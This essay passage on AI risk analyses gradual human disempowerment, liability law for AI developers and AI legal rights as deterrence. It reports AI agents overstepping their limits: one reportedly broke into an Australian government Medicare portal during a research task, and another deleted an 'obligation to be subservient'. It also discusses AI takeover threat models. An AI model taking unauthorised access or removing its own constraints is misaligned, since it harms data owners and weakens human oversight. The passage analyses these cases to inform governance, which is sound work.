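*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes this loss of human staff part of a broader argument that economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they depended on people to function. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, so companies mostly make what people want. Governments have needed taxes and soldiers, which gave them a reason to educate their citizens and extend the vote. States that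 can live on oil revenue instead of taxing their people tend to listen to them less.

If AI did nearly all the work, wages would disappear and governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits. Machines would replace the police and soldiers who might have refused to fire on a crowd. Companies and states that kept people in charge would lose to competitors that did not, so Kulveit and colleagues do not need to assume that any AI plans to take power. People might eventually be unable to afford land, energy or food, even in a very rich economy, because AI businesses could pay more for them.

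One remedy is for the government to tax the AI businesses and share out the money, but this would leave people completely dependent on a government that no longer depended on them.

The history of slavery gives this argument some support. Caribbean planters took more interest in keeping enslaved families alive when replacements were about to become harder to buy, but they still kept those families enslaved.

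*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people would lose their wages but still own the machines. If AIs earned no wages, all income would go to human owners, and if they did, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. The owners would also remain the main buyers of goods and culture. The few people running the leading governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and then agree among themselves to prevent it. The post therefore concludes that power will probably go to a small group of people, unless the AIs are misaligned. Its guess is that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

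This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose power, but people who own no shares would still depend on the goodwill of owners who no longer needed anyone's work. The post also suggests leaving much of the problem until it appears, since it would develop slowly. But striking or withholding taxes works only while somebody needs the labor or the money, so a late response would have less force.

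Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit's group for a different reason. He argues that in their account every feedback makes the danger worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to organise against AI well before it makes them powerless, and thinks the conflict over its expected arrival could change history. The American votes against data centres are an early example. They had force because companies still need land, electricity and permits from people. Kulveit and colleagues fear a later stage, when a state could use AI to predict unrest and stop it before it began. Jedlička's point is therefore strongest before that stage, and the outcome may depend on what people secure by then.

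### Damage by present AI agents

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal and gained access to public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). It was carrying out a health research task (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI took months to disclose the breach, which infuriated Australian officials (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). Emails and texts show there were delays in Canberra too (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

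OpenAI disclosed six other cases in September under a new reporting framework, including one in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient", according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). In October it disclosed four more, which involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these four as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

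Nothing in these accounts of the Medicare breach suggests hostility. The agent had a use for health data and took a route that nobody had authorised. It might have made an error, for example by assuming that its task gave it permission to open the files. Or it might have been indifferent. It could have registered that the files were private and given that fact no weight, or training could have rewarded it for finishing tasks, so that it treated a barrier like any other technical problem and never considered whose barrier it was.

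Researchers can separate these explanations far better for an AI agent than for a company. They cannot rerun DuPont's 1984 decision with a different memo, but they can put an agent in the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail. Suppose a permitted route to some data takes 20 steps and an unauthorised one takes 5. If a clear notice that the data are private makes the agent take the longer route, its earlier choice was probably an error. If it ignores the notice but switches when the permitted route takes only 6 steps, it gives the owners' wishes a small weight. If it never accepts even one extra step, that weight is zero, or close to it. An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would outside one, which is the method's main weakness.

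The case of the "obligation to be subservient" is less like factory smoke. An agent that deletes a limit on its own behaviour may be treating human control as an obstacle, which is how Clark expects a much stronger AI to behave. Or it may be editing instructions it considered irrelevant to the task. A test would have to check whether agents remove such limits more often when the limits obstruct their task.

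These incidents support the premise that AI systems will take access nobody gave them when doing so helps with a task. They are weaker evidence that the systems will seek ever more resources, because a research task ends when the agent has its answer. They are also little guide to how often agents misbehave, since OpenAI chose what to publish and most tasks may have gone well.

### Making developers pay

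Courts cannot punish an agent that owns nothing, but they can make its developer pay. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes this easier for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, and holds the manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product even if nobody was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and, if it refuses, presume the product was defective. They can also ease the burden of proof when the technology is too complex for a victim to show exactly what went wrong. DuPont escaped liability for decades largely because it controlled the evidence, a problem these rules address.

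The directive still lets only individuals claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property, or the destruction or corruption of data they do not use for work. A European government could not use it to claim for an intrusion like the one in Australia. The European Commission proposed a separate law to help people sue over harm caused by AI when someone was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

American courts have begun to apply ordinary product liability to chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbots heavily, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about its design. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide.

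These families knew which product their child had used and had records of the conversations. If an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer, the stranger has to notice the intrusion, trace it, and work out whether the developer or the person who set the task is responsible. Liability therefore gives developers a stronger reason to protect their customers than to protect everyone else, much as DuPont took more care with its workers than with its neighbours.

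In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages against AI developers for near misses, meaning smaller harms that could easily have become a catastrophe. Developers would then pay for the risk they took as well as the damage they caused. He would combine this with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

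Suppose a certain kind of failure has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, and a court values each life at $10 million. The expected harm is $80 billion. Suppose the same failure is also expected to cause $100 million of ordinary damage, for which victims can sue. To make the developer bear the whole risk, courts would have to add $800 in punitive damages to every dollar of ordinary damages. American courts rarely allow anything close to that. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional.

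The most common objection to using liability here is that no one can pay for a catastrophe. In the example, human extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, more than a hundred times all the private wealth in the world, and nobody would be left to collect it. Weil proposes to meet this objection by collecting the money earlier. This works only if near misses happen first, courts recognise them, and the developer can pay $80 billion or buy insurance for it.

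Making investors liable would increase the money available to compensate victims. Shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, however much harm their company does. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), argued that there may be no good reason for this rule when a company injures people who never agreed to deal with it. They suggested making shareholders pay whatever the company could not, in proportion to their holdings. An AI developer could leave its riskiest agents to a small company with few assets, as Allied Chemical did with Kepone. Shareholder liability would make this less useful if the shareholders had enough money to pay.

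Large penalties for near misses would also give developers a reason to hide them. OpenAI might publish fewer incidents if each one could cost it billions, and DuPont's history suggests that a company can keep such a secret for a long time. One remedy would be to greatly reduce the penalties for developers that report promptly, as the EPA did for chemical companies in 1991.

### When no court is strong enough

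If an AI were stronger than any government, courts couldn't deter it from harming people, so something else would have to. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* suggests that the prospect of losing people's future production could do so. Rival AIs might also restrain one another, just as states keep many treaties that no court can enforce because other states can retaliate. But two empires can keep the peace with each other by dividing up a weaker country, so rivalry between AIs would protect people only if some of the AIs cared about them or gained from their survival.

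The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want to give AIs something to lose before they become that strong. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Their main aim is to protect humans, whether or not AIs have welfare. People can now switch off or retrain an AI whose goals they dislike, and it has no property or legal protection. Such an AI would have little to lose by attacking, and people who realised this would have a reason to disable it first.

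A simple game with invented figures shows how trade could change this. If both sides hold back, each gets 3. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Suppose contracts add 3 to what each side gets from peace. If both hold back, each now gets 6, so neither would gain by attacking a peaceful partner and getting 5. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1 instead of 0. The rights therefore have to come with good reasons for trust, such as a record of courts ruling in an AI's favour when it was right.

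The result also depends on a successful attack being worth 5. If it were worth 50, an extra 3 from trade would not stop the AI from attacking. As an AI grows stronger, it can take more from people at less risk. Salib and Goldstein expect human work to remain valuable to AIs through comparative advantage, but that would not protect people whose land and energy were worth more to the AIs than their work. Legal rights seem most useful for AIs that could do serious damage but could not be confident of winning.

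They could also help AIs become too strong to restrain. Grace lists AIs' lack of property and pay among the things that might keep them from gaining much power. The reply to Kulveit's group likewise depends on people owning most of the wealth, or at least being able to tax what AIs earn. An AI that could keep and invest its earnings might eventually own more than its human trading partners. Governments could let AIs hold money and enforce contracts while barring them from buying land or funding election campaigns, but each restriction would also reduce what an AI stood to lose by attacking.
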